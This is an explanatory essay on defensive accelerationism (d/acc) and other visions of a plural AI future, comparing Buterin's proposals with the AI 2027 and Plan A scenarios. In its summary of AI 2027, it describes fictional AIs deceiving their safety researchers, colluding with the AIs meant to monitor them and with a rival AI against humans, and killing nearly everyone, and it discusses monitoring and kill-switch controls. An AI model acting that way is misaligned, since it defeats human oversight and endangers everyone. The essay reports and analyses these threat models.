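# Defensive accelerationism and other optimistic visions of a future with many balanced AIs

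## What a plural AI future is

A plural AI future is one in which many AI systems and their owners hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. Several groups of writers hope for such a future and expect advanced AI to go well because firms, states, communities and their AI systems will check one another. The best known is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. His program, called defensive accelerationism or d/acc, would speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. Others work on AI systems that can negotiate and keep agreements, on markets in which many specialized AIs trade, or on ways to widen access to capable AI.

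Much other writing about advanced AI describes a future in which one project pulls ahead and builds a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Everything then depends on the aims of that system and the people who control it. The usual points of comparison are two long scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. One describes this kind of future, and the other is an attempt to lay out a way to avoid it.

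### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors trail it by three to nine months. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The web edition gives its goal as predictive accuracy and says that it makes no recommendations.

*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates programming and then AI research in early 2027. China steals the company's model, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, stays about two months behind. By September OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, an AI that its safety researchers suspect of working against them. After a whistleblower leaks their memo, government officials join the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

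The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. By mid-2028, Agent-5 far surpasses human experts in every field and has the government's trust. Agent-5 reaches an understanding with DeepCent's AI, and both governments accept a joint replacement, Consensus-1, as the main part of an arms agreement. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. It eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, and the committee uses this power largely for the good of the world.

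Whether the scenario ends in extinction or prosperity depends on how two members vote. Such a vote is a decisive moment, a single event or choice that determines the whole outcome of a story. It matters this much because OpenBrain is close to a decisive lead, an advantage large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project predicts that the leading country will gain such an advantage by default, so the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender.

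A two-month lead is large if AI greatly speeds up research. In the same summary, a superhuman AI researcher multiplies the pace of AI research by 25. At that pace, a rival two months behind is missing about fifty months of progress at the old speed.

The story includes many checks on AI, and most of them fail. Older models read every line of code, but Agent-4 is much smarter than they are. When OpenBrain later uses Agent-4 to help monitor Agent-5, the two collude. (Collusion here means secret or tacit cooperation among AIs that are supposed to check one another.) China's own powerful AI doesn't help either, because it and OpenBrain's AI agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Having many separate AIs therefore guarantees little if they can coordinate better with one another than with the people relying on them.

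In the slowdown ending, by contrast, OpenBrain locks the memory bank that half a million copies of Agent-4 share. Researchers then ask isolated copies the same questions and catch them lying, because the copies can no longer agree on a story and their lies contradict each other. But power later becomes concentrated again. The president effectively shuts down the five trailing American projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

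The AI Futures Project has since loosened the assumption of a single front-runner. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) begins with two strong competitors only one month behind OpenBrain, to reflect the competition among several companies for the lead at the start of 2026.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The second scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. It recommends a course in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote parts of the new scenario, explained how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

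The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies keep training models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at roughly the level of the best human experts. These AIs stay inside guarded data centers, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend. Around 2040, if the evidence is good enough, governments give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy.

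The delay is about a decade because the agreement will not last indefinitely, as arms control treaties lapse. The planners calculate that the 1.5 percent of chips a cheating government might hide could produce a dangerous AI in somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let small, easily hidden facilities do the same.

Plan A has much in common with the plural visions. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to advance slowly instead of racing in secret. One of its four principles, described by Rodriguez and Kokotajlo (2026) in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is to let other companies and countries catch up with the leader. Each country regulates its own companies and can verify what the others do, without a single world regulator. The plan also prepares for its own collapse.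 Because ten years of new chips would make a resumed race much faster, the United States and China would each hold kill switches for the other's new data centers, or they would build the centers in third countries (for example, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada), where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed.

Still, the whole plan depends on one agreement between two governments, starting with a decision by an American president in 2028 or 2029. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if it happens. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that controlling large data centers would not stop researchers from discovering an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another replied that Plan A includes serious efforts to slow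 algorithmic progress too. If those efforts failed, neither government could still judge the other's AI capabilities by counting its chips.

### The plural alternative

In a plural future, power stays spread among many actors. Failures are partial, so an attack that succeeds in one city or one company's network fails in others, and the survivors repair the damage and adapt. Safety requires continuous work, like sanitation or bridge maintenance, and no committee vote or treaty solves the problem permanently.

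*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) objects to a future dominated by one superintelligent AI because, even if it goes well, humanity depends on that AI staying aligned. Buterin considers it an open question whether the leading AI could easily eliminate everyone else, and thinks choices made now can influence the answer. Defenders also do not need to be able to win outright. A powerful AI that already holds a strong position has much to lose, so a high probability that its attack would partly fail might deter it from trying. This argument assumes that the attacker weighs its risks, and it is much less reassuring for people in the places where the attack succeeds.

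Such a future can last only if the leading AIs stay close in strength. Buterin explained the difficulty in 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. If one developer's AI starts 20 percent stronger than its rival's and both grow exponentially at the same rate (dx/dt = kx, where x is strength), the leader is still 20 percent ahead after ten years. But if stronger AI also speeds up its own improvement, so that dx/dt = kx², the leader is 50 percent ahead by the time the rival has doubled in strength, and six times as strong by the time the rival has grown fivefold. It would be even worse if one developer found a sudden leap first and used it to find all the others. Buterin openly wondered whether competing AIs would stay close, which depends on the shape of the growth curve.

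Having many AIs of similar power does not by itself bring peace, because each is a possible attacker if attacking is easy. *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*, the Future of Life Institute's interview with Nora Ammann, a specialist at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, names two dangers in its subtitle, domination and chaos. Which danger is nearer depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend, at a given state of technology.

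The term "offense-defense balance" comes from the study of war. Van Evera (1998) proposed measuring it by either the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources or the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. Changes in fortification and artillery have shifted the balance. Behind high stone walls, a small garrison could hold off a far larger army for months, and a minor lord could defy a king. Fifteenth-century siege cannon could break such walls in days or weeks, so attackers needed less of an advantage, which favored rulers rich enough to own cannon. Engineers then built low, thick, angled ramparts, and sieges grew long again. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses models of invasions and cyberattacks to argue that the balance can also shift with how much both sides spend.

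### Three kinds of check

Visions of a plural AI future rely on technology that makes attacks harder, rules and bargains, and wide access to AI. Most combine these in different proportions.

D/acc and the scenarios that other writers have built from it center on defensive technology. Cleaner indoor air slows an epidemic no matter who started it, and software without exploitable flaws resists every intruder. Such protections work even when the parties do not trust each other and no one has identified the attacker in advance. They fail when attackers find a way around them or people do not install them, and the harm then depends on what other defenses are in place.

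Rules and bargains among AI systems and their owners matter most in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can negotiate and keep agreements. Markets of AI agents also depend on them, through contracts and prices, and Plan A applies the same idea to governments. The parties watch each other and lose something if they cheat. A bargain can fail if a party cheats undetected, or if the AIs collude, as in *AI 2027*, where two AIs make an agreement that serves them rather than humans.

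Proposals to spread access to AI assume that a defender needs tools nearly as good as the attacker's. They include publicly run AI services and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and change. In Buterin's example, a superhumanly persuasive AI tries to manipulate a person who has a loyal, slightly weaker AI analyzing the messages. Access also limits the power of developers and governments, because users who can run a model themselves do not need a supplier's permission. But attackers can use open-weight models too, and nobody can recall a model after its release.

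These checks depend on one another. Wide access to AI leads toward chaos when attack is easy, and a bargain between very unequal parties lasts only as long as it suits the stronger one. Buterin's d/acc therefore draws on both access and defense, though he adds that open release does not by itself make faster frontier progress good.

### Two views that are easy to confuse with it

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that people should build everything faster, including AI. Buterin chose the name d/acc in reply to it. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) appeared a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for technology and markets, and it opens with drawings of a person on a road. In the accelerationist drawing, which is an opponent's simplified version of the view, danger lies behind and utopia ahead, so speed is all that matters. Buterin's version keeps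 the danger behind but gives the road several branches, some good and some bad, and he argues that maximizing profit will not automatically lead to the good ones. Both camps fear centralized power, and people in both praised the essay, but they disagree about restraint. In 2024 Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 percent, and in 2025 he still favored slowing superintelligence down, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

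Other people are calm about AI because they expect it to remain an ordinary technology, as disruptive as the printing press but manageable with existing institutions. On that view, a decisive lead is unlikely whatever anyone does, and special efforts to prevent one are mostly wasted. Alexander, writing about Plan A, concedes that his argument for a slowdown no longer matters if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s. Buterin does not assume that AI will be ordinary. He thinks it may belong with the rare cases in which a more capable species displaced a weaker one, and his reply to *AI 2027* accepts the scenario's extraordinary technology for the sake of argument. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit its buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

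## Buterin's program of defensive accelerationism

Buterin shares much of the enthusiasm for technology in Marc Andreessen's manifesto. His reply, *My techno-optimism*, includes a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which both world wars appear as dips in a line that keeps rising. He concludes that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm.

Buterin uses environmental examples to argue that profit alone will not pick the right technologies. London's air is far cleaner than it once was, and the ozone layer is recovering from industrial damage. Newer technology repaired the harm done by older technology, but only because people set out to repair it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to save the ozone layer. Solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to pay for the research.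 He concludes that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that people have to choose it. He credits effective altruists with the idea of favoring protective technologies, which they call differential technology development, and adds a claim about politics.

### Mountains and castles

If free societies last longer where defense is easy, technology that makes defense easier everywhere should help them last. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and many Swiss do not know who their president is. Buterin attributes the survival of this loosely governed country partly to shrewd policy and partly to its mountains. Difficult terrain also helped the stateless peoples of Zomia, the Southeast Asian highlands described by the anthropologist James C. Scott, keep their freedom. The open Eurasian steppe, which is easy to invade,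 produced the opposite kind of government.

These examples are chosen to fit the argument. Denmark is free despite being flat, and mountains have sheltered warlords as well as Swiss cantons. A castle also favors defense, but it protects the lord who owns it. Buterin says in his later essay that he wants the Swiss kind of defense, not the feudal kind, which is why "democratic" and "decentralized" belong in the definition of d/acc.

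AI makes the question more urgent for Buterin because it removes an old limit on tyranny. Even a despotic emperor could not watch everyone, and he had to rely on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. In 2023 OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. Buterin fears that AI would also let a board of five people control a country, using software to review surveillance footage and robots as an army.

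He also thinks groups are bad at deciding whom to punish. Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects around Ethereum, uses quadratic funding, a formula that rewards having many donors more than having large donations. In its pure form, a hundred people who give a dollar each earn a project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 earns it only $100. After some Twitter influencers collected large sums, Buterin proposed also letting people pay to reduce a project's share. Many participants hated the idea. Defensive technology reduces the need for such judgments. If software is secure, governments have fewer hackers to hunt, and if vaccines arrive quickly, nobody needs to go after people for spreading a disease.

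### The four domains

Buterin sorts defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. In the world of atoms, he divides it by scale, into large physical things and biology. In the world of bits, he divides it into cyber defense, where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, and information defense, where they cannot.

For large-scale physical defense, he considers sturdy infrastructure more neglected than missile shields, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. The example is awkward because a single company runs Starlink and can switch it off, and in the same essay he warns against routing the world's communications through central choke points.

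One of Buterin's goals in biology is a nasal spray vaccine, available within a month of an outbreak's start, that local factories can make from a published recipe and people can give themselves. Threats of retaliation are less useful against engineered viruses than against missiles, because a virus's maker may never be identified. Buterin also hopes that such tools would make mandates unnecessary.

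The cyber example is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A passport carries a digital signature from the government that issued it. Its holder can use that signature to prove to a website that she is a citizen of some country and has not registered before, without revealing her name or passport number. The site can then keep out spam and fake accounts. Buterin's community tried the method with Zupass, an app for tickets and anonymous polls that thousands of people used at a 2023 conference.

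For information defense, he points to Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm favors notes that people on different sides of politics both approve, so one camp cannot push a correction through by numbers alone.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that classifying technologies as defensive or offensive is harder than it looks. Many states with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and one group can kill another by withholding a vaccine. He finds it somewhat easier to ask whose interest a technology serves. Buterin admits that the distinction is blurry, but replies that "freedom" is blurry too and is still a useful idea. However, d/acc is meant to guide people who are deciding what to build, and in unclear cases they will be classifying their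 own work. By 2025 Buterin was complaining about people who had adopted the name d/acc but described their focus as offense.

### Why he wants all three parts

Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) defends the combination by dropping one part at a time.

Without the emphasis on defense, d/acc becomes a decentralized version of e/acc. That version might prevent the particular dictatorship its supporters fear. But where attack is easy, a catastrophe could still happen at any time, and a protector could still take power and never give it back. This version also does not protect humans as a group from losing control to AI.

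Without decentralization, a safety program would be run by central authorities, and Buterin objects that these are often the source of the danger. He gives Covid as an example. Research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic (its origin is still disputed), the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures provoked a political backlash.

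The remaining option is to keep defense and decentralization but give up acceleration. The world would lose the benefits of growth, and whoever secretly kept advancing would get ahead. Buterin grants that restraint sometimes works, and cites the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as a success so far. He says restraint cannot last forever, but offers little evidence for how soon it must fail. More than half a century of nuclear restraint suggests that a slowdown can last long enough to be useful, and Buterin himself later relies on a much shorter slowdown.

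### From tools to merger

Defensive work in the four domains makes the world safer, but it doesn't settle what happens when AI becomes much smarter than the people using it. Buterin considers several answers in his 2023 essay and finds most of them unsatisfactory.

One approach is to give a single trusted project control of the technology. Buterin asked his followers on three platforms whether they would rather see advanced AI monopolized by one group with a ten-year head start or delayed by a decade for everyone. Depending on the poll, the group was a company, a government or an international body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen notes that people who follow the founder of a currency outside state control would naturally prefer delay, and the polls are weak evidence about anyone else.

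Another answer is a balance among many AIs, which Buterin calls "polytheistic" AI. He doubts such a balance would last, partly because of his experience with Ethereum. Ethereum depends on many computers that can run different versions of its software, and it is safer if no version dominates. The share of the leading version, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only because people campaigned to reduce it. Buterin argues that once AIs are stronger than people, no outside force could restore a lost balance. Nielsen agrees, because information markets so often go to one winner.

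Buterin would not be satisfied with a stable balance either if it left humans as the AIs' pets, which is how he sees the humans in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels. He doubts that humans could simply stay in charge of smarter machines. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and thinks most of them could talk the child into signing a document that freed them. Nielsen replies that people still run the world chess championship, even though computers have long played far better than they do. But Buterin is worried about systems that can act beyond a chessboard, in the world.

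Buterin would prefer to join humans and AI step by step. Developers would first build tools that need a person's continual guidance, such as an image editor in which the artist and the AI take turns. He told 80,000 Hours that making a picture for a specific purpose often takes twenty rounds of correction. Eye tracking and sensors that read muscle signals would speed up the exchange. Brain-computer interfaces could then cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might upload their minds and merge with the AI entirely. Because people would use their own judgment at every step, they would have less reason to hand long-term planning to the machine. Buterin wants open-source groups to lead the work on brain-computer interfaces because these devices would read and write people's thoughts.

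Buterin himself says that in a competitive world, civilizations that reduce humans' role would outperform those that insist on human control. Until humans had almost fully merged with AI, a person in the loop would slow down a system that thinks a thousand times faster. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suspected that merging was a vain hope. It would certainly take time, and independent AI could arrive first.

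### Liability when time is short

The criticism of the first essay that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that society could build all these defenses if it had fifty years, but that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, accelerating good technologies is not enough and someone must also slow the dangerous ones. Buterin had partly answered this in 2024, when he said that his own forecasts ranged from five years to five hundred and that anyone who wants more time should know how they would use it. In 2025 he went further and considered which regulations he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

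Buterin worried that such rules quickly become outdated. SB 1047, the California bill that dominated the 2024 debate, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

He therefore turns first to liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, because it does not depend on any particular technology. He discusses four groups who might bear it:

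- **Users** decide what an AI does. If they must pay for the damage, they will want products that follow their instructions closely, and developers will have less reason to build AI that acts on its own. Some users are poor or anonymous and could never pay for a disaster, but Buterin replies that a developer's average customer is not.
- **Deployers**, the companies that offer a model as a service, have more money and can decide how to restrict it. This works less well for open-weight models, though he expects the most powerful models to be closed.
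- **Developers** also have money and influence over safety. Buterin suggests a kind of tax on control: people may build things they don't control, but those who keep control must use some of it for the public's purposes.
- **Owners of hijacked equipment** would pay if an AI took over their machines and used them to cause catastrophic harm. A laboratory could be liable, for example, if an AI broke into its DNA synthesizer and made a pathogen.

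The rule for hijacked equipment fits d/acc best. It would give every laboratory and data center a reason to improve its security before an attack, no matter who built the attacking AI, and no central office would have to choose the method. The rule is also harsh, since the owner is a victim too, and a small laboratory may be unable to stop an intruder far more capable than its staff. Liability in general is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company little more reason to prevent a disaster that would kill millions than one that would only bankrupt it. Buterin admits that armies mostly escape liability.

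### The hardware pause

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical time. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a secure chip that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. If any of the three declined to sign, all the equipment would stop. The signatures would not name particular machines, so the bodies could not authorize one data center without authorizing all of them.

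Buterin thinks a tenfold to hundredfold cut in computing power could decide whether people win a fast-moving struggle with a runaway AI. He also thinks one year of wartime effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. He expects hardware regulation to remain effective because better AI has kept needing more computing power. The scheme would fail if a new method produced dangerous AI on modest hardware, and so would Plan A's count of chips.

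This proposal is odd for d/acc. The 2023 essay objected to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power," and cited OpenAI as a warning, after a few board members had tried to fire the chief executive for reasons they would not explain. The proposal would let three bodies stop most of the world's AI, and a great deal might depend on whether they recognized the right week to do it, which comes close to a decisive moment.

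Buterin thinks the two are compatible for several reasons. The signers could only stop everyone at once, so no country could exempt its army or use the switch to pull ahead. He contrasts this with former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win a decisive advantage and then force limits on China. The switch would do developers little harm until someone used it. Laptops and other consumer devices would keep working, and people would oppose extending the scheme to these devices because going online for a signature every week would be a nuisance.

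He also calls the pause a stopgap. What needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years, so a pause can only buy time for other defenses. He matches three of these defenses to ways an AI might take over: cyber defense against hacking computers, biological defense against releasing a plague, and information defense against manipulating people.

These reasons largely address the fear of domination, since a power to halt everyone equally is much less useful to a would-be ruler than a power to choose who may continue. They do less to address the dependence on a few people's judgment. Any one body could threaten to withhold its signature to get something it wanted. The bodies might also keep signing out of habit every week until it was too late. And the chips must be in place long before the crisis, because equipment without them would keep running. Still, the stakes are lower than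 in the committee vote in *AI 2027*. A needless halt would waste up to two years of computing, and if the halt came too late, the defenses already built would still be there.

Buterin kept to the idea when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers in December 2025. He answered that society should build a "pause button" able to cut computing by 90 to 99 percent in an emergency, but leave development alone for now, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI Data* (2025). Inshorts' *Vitalik Buterin rejects Sanders' call to pause AI data centres* (2025) adds that he feared a moratorium would hurt smaller and decentralized projects.

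### Nielsen's reservations

Nielsen calls Buterin's conclusion "a terrific vision" and likes how the essay handles tensions that other ideologies leave out. His main worry is what he calls recipes for ruin, technologies that could wreck civilization and are trivial to make once someone knows how. People have coped with past dangers, such as damage to the ozone layer, because they responded more strongly as the threat grew. A recipe for ruin might leave no time for a response. Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, the only protection may be never to discover them, and d/acc offers no guidance on how to avoid discovering them.

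Nielsen also doubts that open-source technology spreads power as widely as its supporters believe. Anyone may rewrite an open-source browser, but almost nobody has the skill or time, so control stays with the people who make it. A superintelligent assistant might do the rewriting on request, but he expects this to help only somewhat, because specifying exactly what one wants is a rare skill, as film directing shows.

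His remaining objection is that markets supply too little safety because it is largely a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. He says the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin asks developers to build profitable things that protect people, but the 2023 essay does not explain how to make protection more profitable.

Liability is a partial answer because it makes poor security expensive. Buterin also proposes new ways to pay for public goods. He concedes that quadratic funding becomes a popularity contest that gives money to visible apps and none to the obscure software they depend on. Under his alternative, deep funding, jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. The questions are narrow because people answer broad ones badly. In one well-known study, people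 offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Each juror sees only a small sample of comparisons, competing AI models estimate the rest, and the system combines the models in whatever proportions best match the jurors' answers. Buterin needs a method like this because the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, are still proprietary.

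### Money and organizations

Some of this work predates the name "defensive accelerationism." In 2021 a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, paid for two organizations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief first responded to India's Covid emergency and went on to build up medical research there. Buterin describes Balvi as a funder of ambitious projects against airborne disease, including germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap rapid tests and the vaccine developers RaDVaC and PopVax. Balvi requires the projects it supports to be open source.

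The investment firm Entrepreneur First took up the idea in 2024 under the name def/acc. Its co-founder Matt Clifford, who had helped lead negotiations for Britain's AI Safety Summit, announced a London program for founders of defensive companies in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024). Founders received living expenses for twelve weeks. If the firm then chose to invest, it paid $125,000 for 8 percent of the company and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Microsoft contributed cloud computing credits.

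Clifford keeps defense and acceleration in his version but says much less about decentralization. He contrasts banning dangerous technology ("blunt the spear") with building protection against it ("strengthen the shield"), and his examples include missile defense and tools that governments could use against terrorists. Buterin is more ambivalent about military technology, because being enthusiastic about it requires trusting that the dominant power will usually be in the right. The startups in the program are ordinary private investments and, unlike Balvi's projects, don't have to publish what they make.

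Devcon, the Ethereum developer conference, devoted a full day to d/acc in November 2024. Buterin opened it with a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), and joined the closing panel with Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. Sessions covered subjects from disease and physical resilience to neurotechnology. Buterin wrote afterwards that people from distant fields had become interested in one another's work, though he has a stake in the program. He has also continued to debate accelerationists. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's firm a16z, he and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc, debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

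Although d/acc is meant to avoid central points of control, it still depends heavily on one donor, Buterin. He made the largest recent commitment in January 2026, when he set aside 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, to spend over several years on open and verifiable technology, from secure hardware and operating systems to biotech. He has since sold slightly more ether than that, for about $35 million, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin ETH sales hit $35 million, exceeding planned 16,384 ETH allocation*.

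## Two written futures: a pandemic in 2042 and a d/acc world in 2035

Buterin mostly argues about principles and policies in his essays, but *d/acc: one year later* opens with a very short story about a disease outbreak in 2042. Later in 2025, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published a much longer scenario of a d/acc world in 2035. These are the program's nearest equivalents to *AI 2027*, and they describe what people would own and do if d/acc worked.

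### An outbreak in 2042

Buterin tells his story in the second person. "You" hear reports of a possible pandemic in your city and are not very alarmed, because most such reports come to nothing. The last two real threats never got far, since sewage monitoring and open-source analysis of social media caught them very early. This one looks more serious. Prediction markets give a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases. (In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays a dollar and sells for 60 cents implies a chance of about 60 percent.)

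Scientists sequenced the virus only yesterday, but an update already lets pocket air testers detect it in a single breath, or in the air of a room after 15 minutes. Open-source instructions for a vaccine should follow within weeks, and any modern medical facility will have the equipment to make it. For now, most people do nothing more than rely on the filters and ventilation already in their buildings.

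You have an immune condition, so you are more careful. Your personal assistant is an open-source AI that runs on your device and usually helps with directions and restaurants. It now recommends only places with the safest air, using readings that thousands of people share from their testers and carbon dioxide sensors. Zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy protect the contributors. Differential privacy adds random noise to data so that nobody can work out what any one person supplied. Anyone who hesitates to contribute can ask an AI assistant to check the formal verification of these privacy tools, which is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property.

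Two months later the outbreak is over. About 60 percent of people followed a basic protocol of putting on a mask if the tester beeps and staying home after testing positive. Simulations in the story suggest that the disease could have been five times worse than Covid, yet it hardly disrupts anyone's life.

Many people share the work of saving the city. Some sequence the virus, others write the update, and building owners installed the filters long before. No government orders anyone to do anything, no company or AI finds a cure, and Buterin does not credit the vaccine with ending the outbreak. Unlike in *AI 2027*, where two committee members decide the fate of the world, the outcome here doesn't depend on a few people, and the outbreak ends even if two in five ignore the protocol.

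In the story, early detection stops two outbreaks but not the third, which the filters and masks then contain. A mistaken market forecast would do limited harm, because the filters run whatever the market predicts. This matters because the record of such markets is mixed. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that they sometimes beat other methods at predicting elections, but that some researchers doubt they can rival expert scientists. By 2042 the forecasters may be AIs. In a recent tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the top two places and an AI came third.

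The ending depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1. In the story, filters lower it part of the way, and the protocol then brings it below 1. A rough calculation shows how far the filters must lower it. If the protocol works perfectly, the 60 percent who follow it infect nobody, and the reproduction number falls to 40 percent of its earlier value. Filters must therefore already have brought it below 2.5. If following the protocol only halves the infections a person causes, the number falls to 70 percent of its earlier value, and filters must already have brought it below about 1.4.

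But a reproduction number just below 1 would not end an outbreak in two months. If five days pass between one infection and the next, two months allow twelve rounds of infection. After twelve rounds, 10,000 infections per round would fall to about 2,800 at a reproduction number of 0.9, and to two or three at 0.5. To get from 3 to 0.5 with a perfect protocol, filters would have to prevent more than half of all infections, which is demanding for equipment that people must install before they have heard of the virus.

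The layers of defense are also less independent than they look. Every tester needs the same genetic sequence and a correct update. If the testers missed a mutated form of the virus, they would stay silent, and people waiting for a beep would leave their masks off. Formal proofs would not help, because they concern the privacy software and cannot show that the air readings are right.

Nobody in the story tries to defeat these defenses, for example by releasing several viruses at once or by sabotaging the testers' updates before an attack. No war cuts off the supply of filters. The most surprising omission is advanced AI. In the same essay, Buterin takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence is only a few years away, yet the only AIs in the story, set seventeen years later, give recommendations and check proofs. There is no hostile AI, and no company is far ahead of the rest. Buterin's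 liability rules and hardware pause play no part. The story shows how a society might handle a natural disease if the transition to advanced AI had already gone well.

The story also leaves out who paid for the filters, which matters because Nielsen objects that markets supply too little safety. The essay offers a partial answer, that technologies for surviving are often closely related to technologies for thriving. Solar panels and batteries keep a town running when it is cut off, and they also supply clean power on ordinary days. Small, cheap medical imagers could help treat cancer and also serve as parts of brain-computer interfaces. If Buterin is right, people will buy a lot of protective equipment for everyday reasons. The Foresight Institute's scenario relies heavily on this idea.

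### Microgrids and seed co-ops

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the 2035 scenario for the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, along with a companion scenario about what they call Tool AI. They interviewed experts and revised both through several rounds of feedback. The thirteen contributors to the d/acc scenario include Buterin, the economist Glen Weyl, Kevin Owocki of Gitcoin, and Soham Sankaran of PopVax, one of the vaccine developers that Buterin's Balvi fund supports. Two other contributors work at the Foresight Institute.

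The Foresight Institute presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not as predictions, and the contributors do not necessarily endorse them. Many contributors build or promote the kinds of technology the d/acc scenario describes, so they were well qualified to correct details but less likely to conclude that the whole approach would fail.

The scenario is most concrete about energy. Passages that a reader quoted under the Foresight Institute's announcement describe neighborhoods with microgrids, small local networks of solar panels and batteries. The owners buy power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. They also earn money by helping to stabilize the main grid and by using less power when demand is high. During a blackout, a microgrid disconnects at once and runs on its own. AI software predicts demand and moves power among the central grid, community batteries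 and electric cars. Some communities also store energy as hydrogen.

These systems spread by 2035 because equipment gets cheaper and owners find new ways to make money from it. Few people set out to leave the grid. The most successful projects sell services to it and use the income to pay for the backup power.

Farms in shipping containers and cooperatives that keep seeds similarly supplement large-scale agriculture, so that a region has food if distant supplies fail. Researchers divide their careers among universities, open-source projects and companies, and test their claims on prediction markets. A scientist who loses a grant or offends a department head then has other sources of income and reputation. Government also becomes more local, guided by subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest unit able to handle a decision should make it. Technology supports this by letting people cooperate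 without giving up their privacy.

The actors are therefore mostly communities, co-ops and individual professionals. They typically face a breakdown elsewhere, such as a blackout or a missed food delivery, and respond with a local backup. This is a plausible way to make a society sturdier, and much of it would be worth having even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

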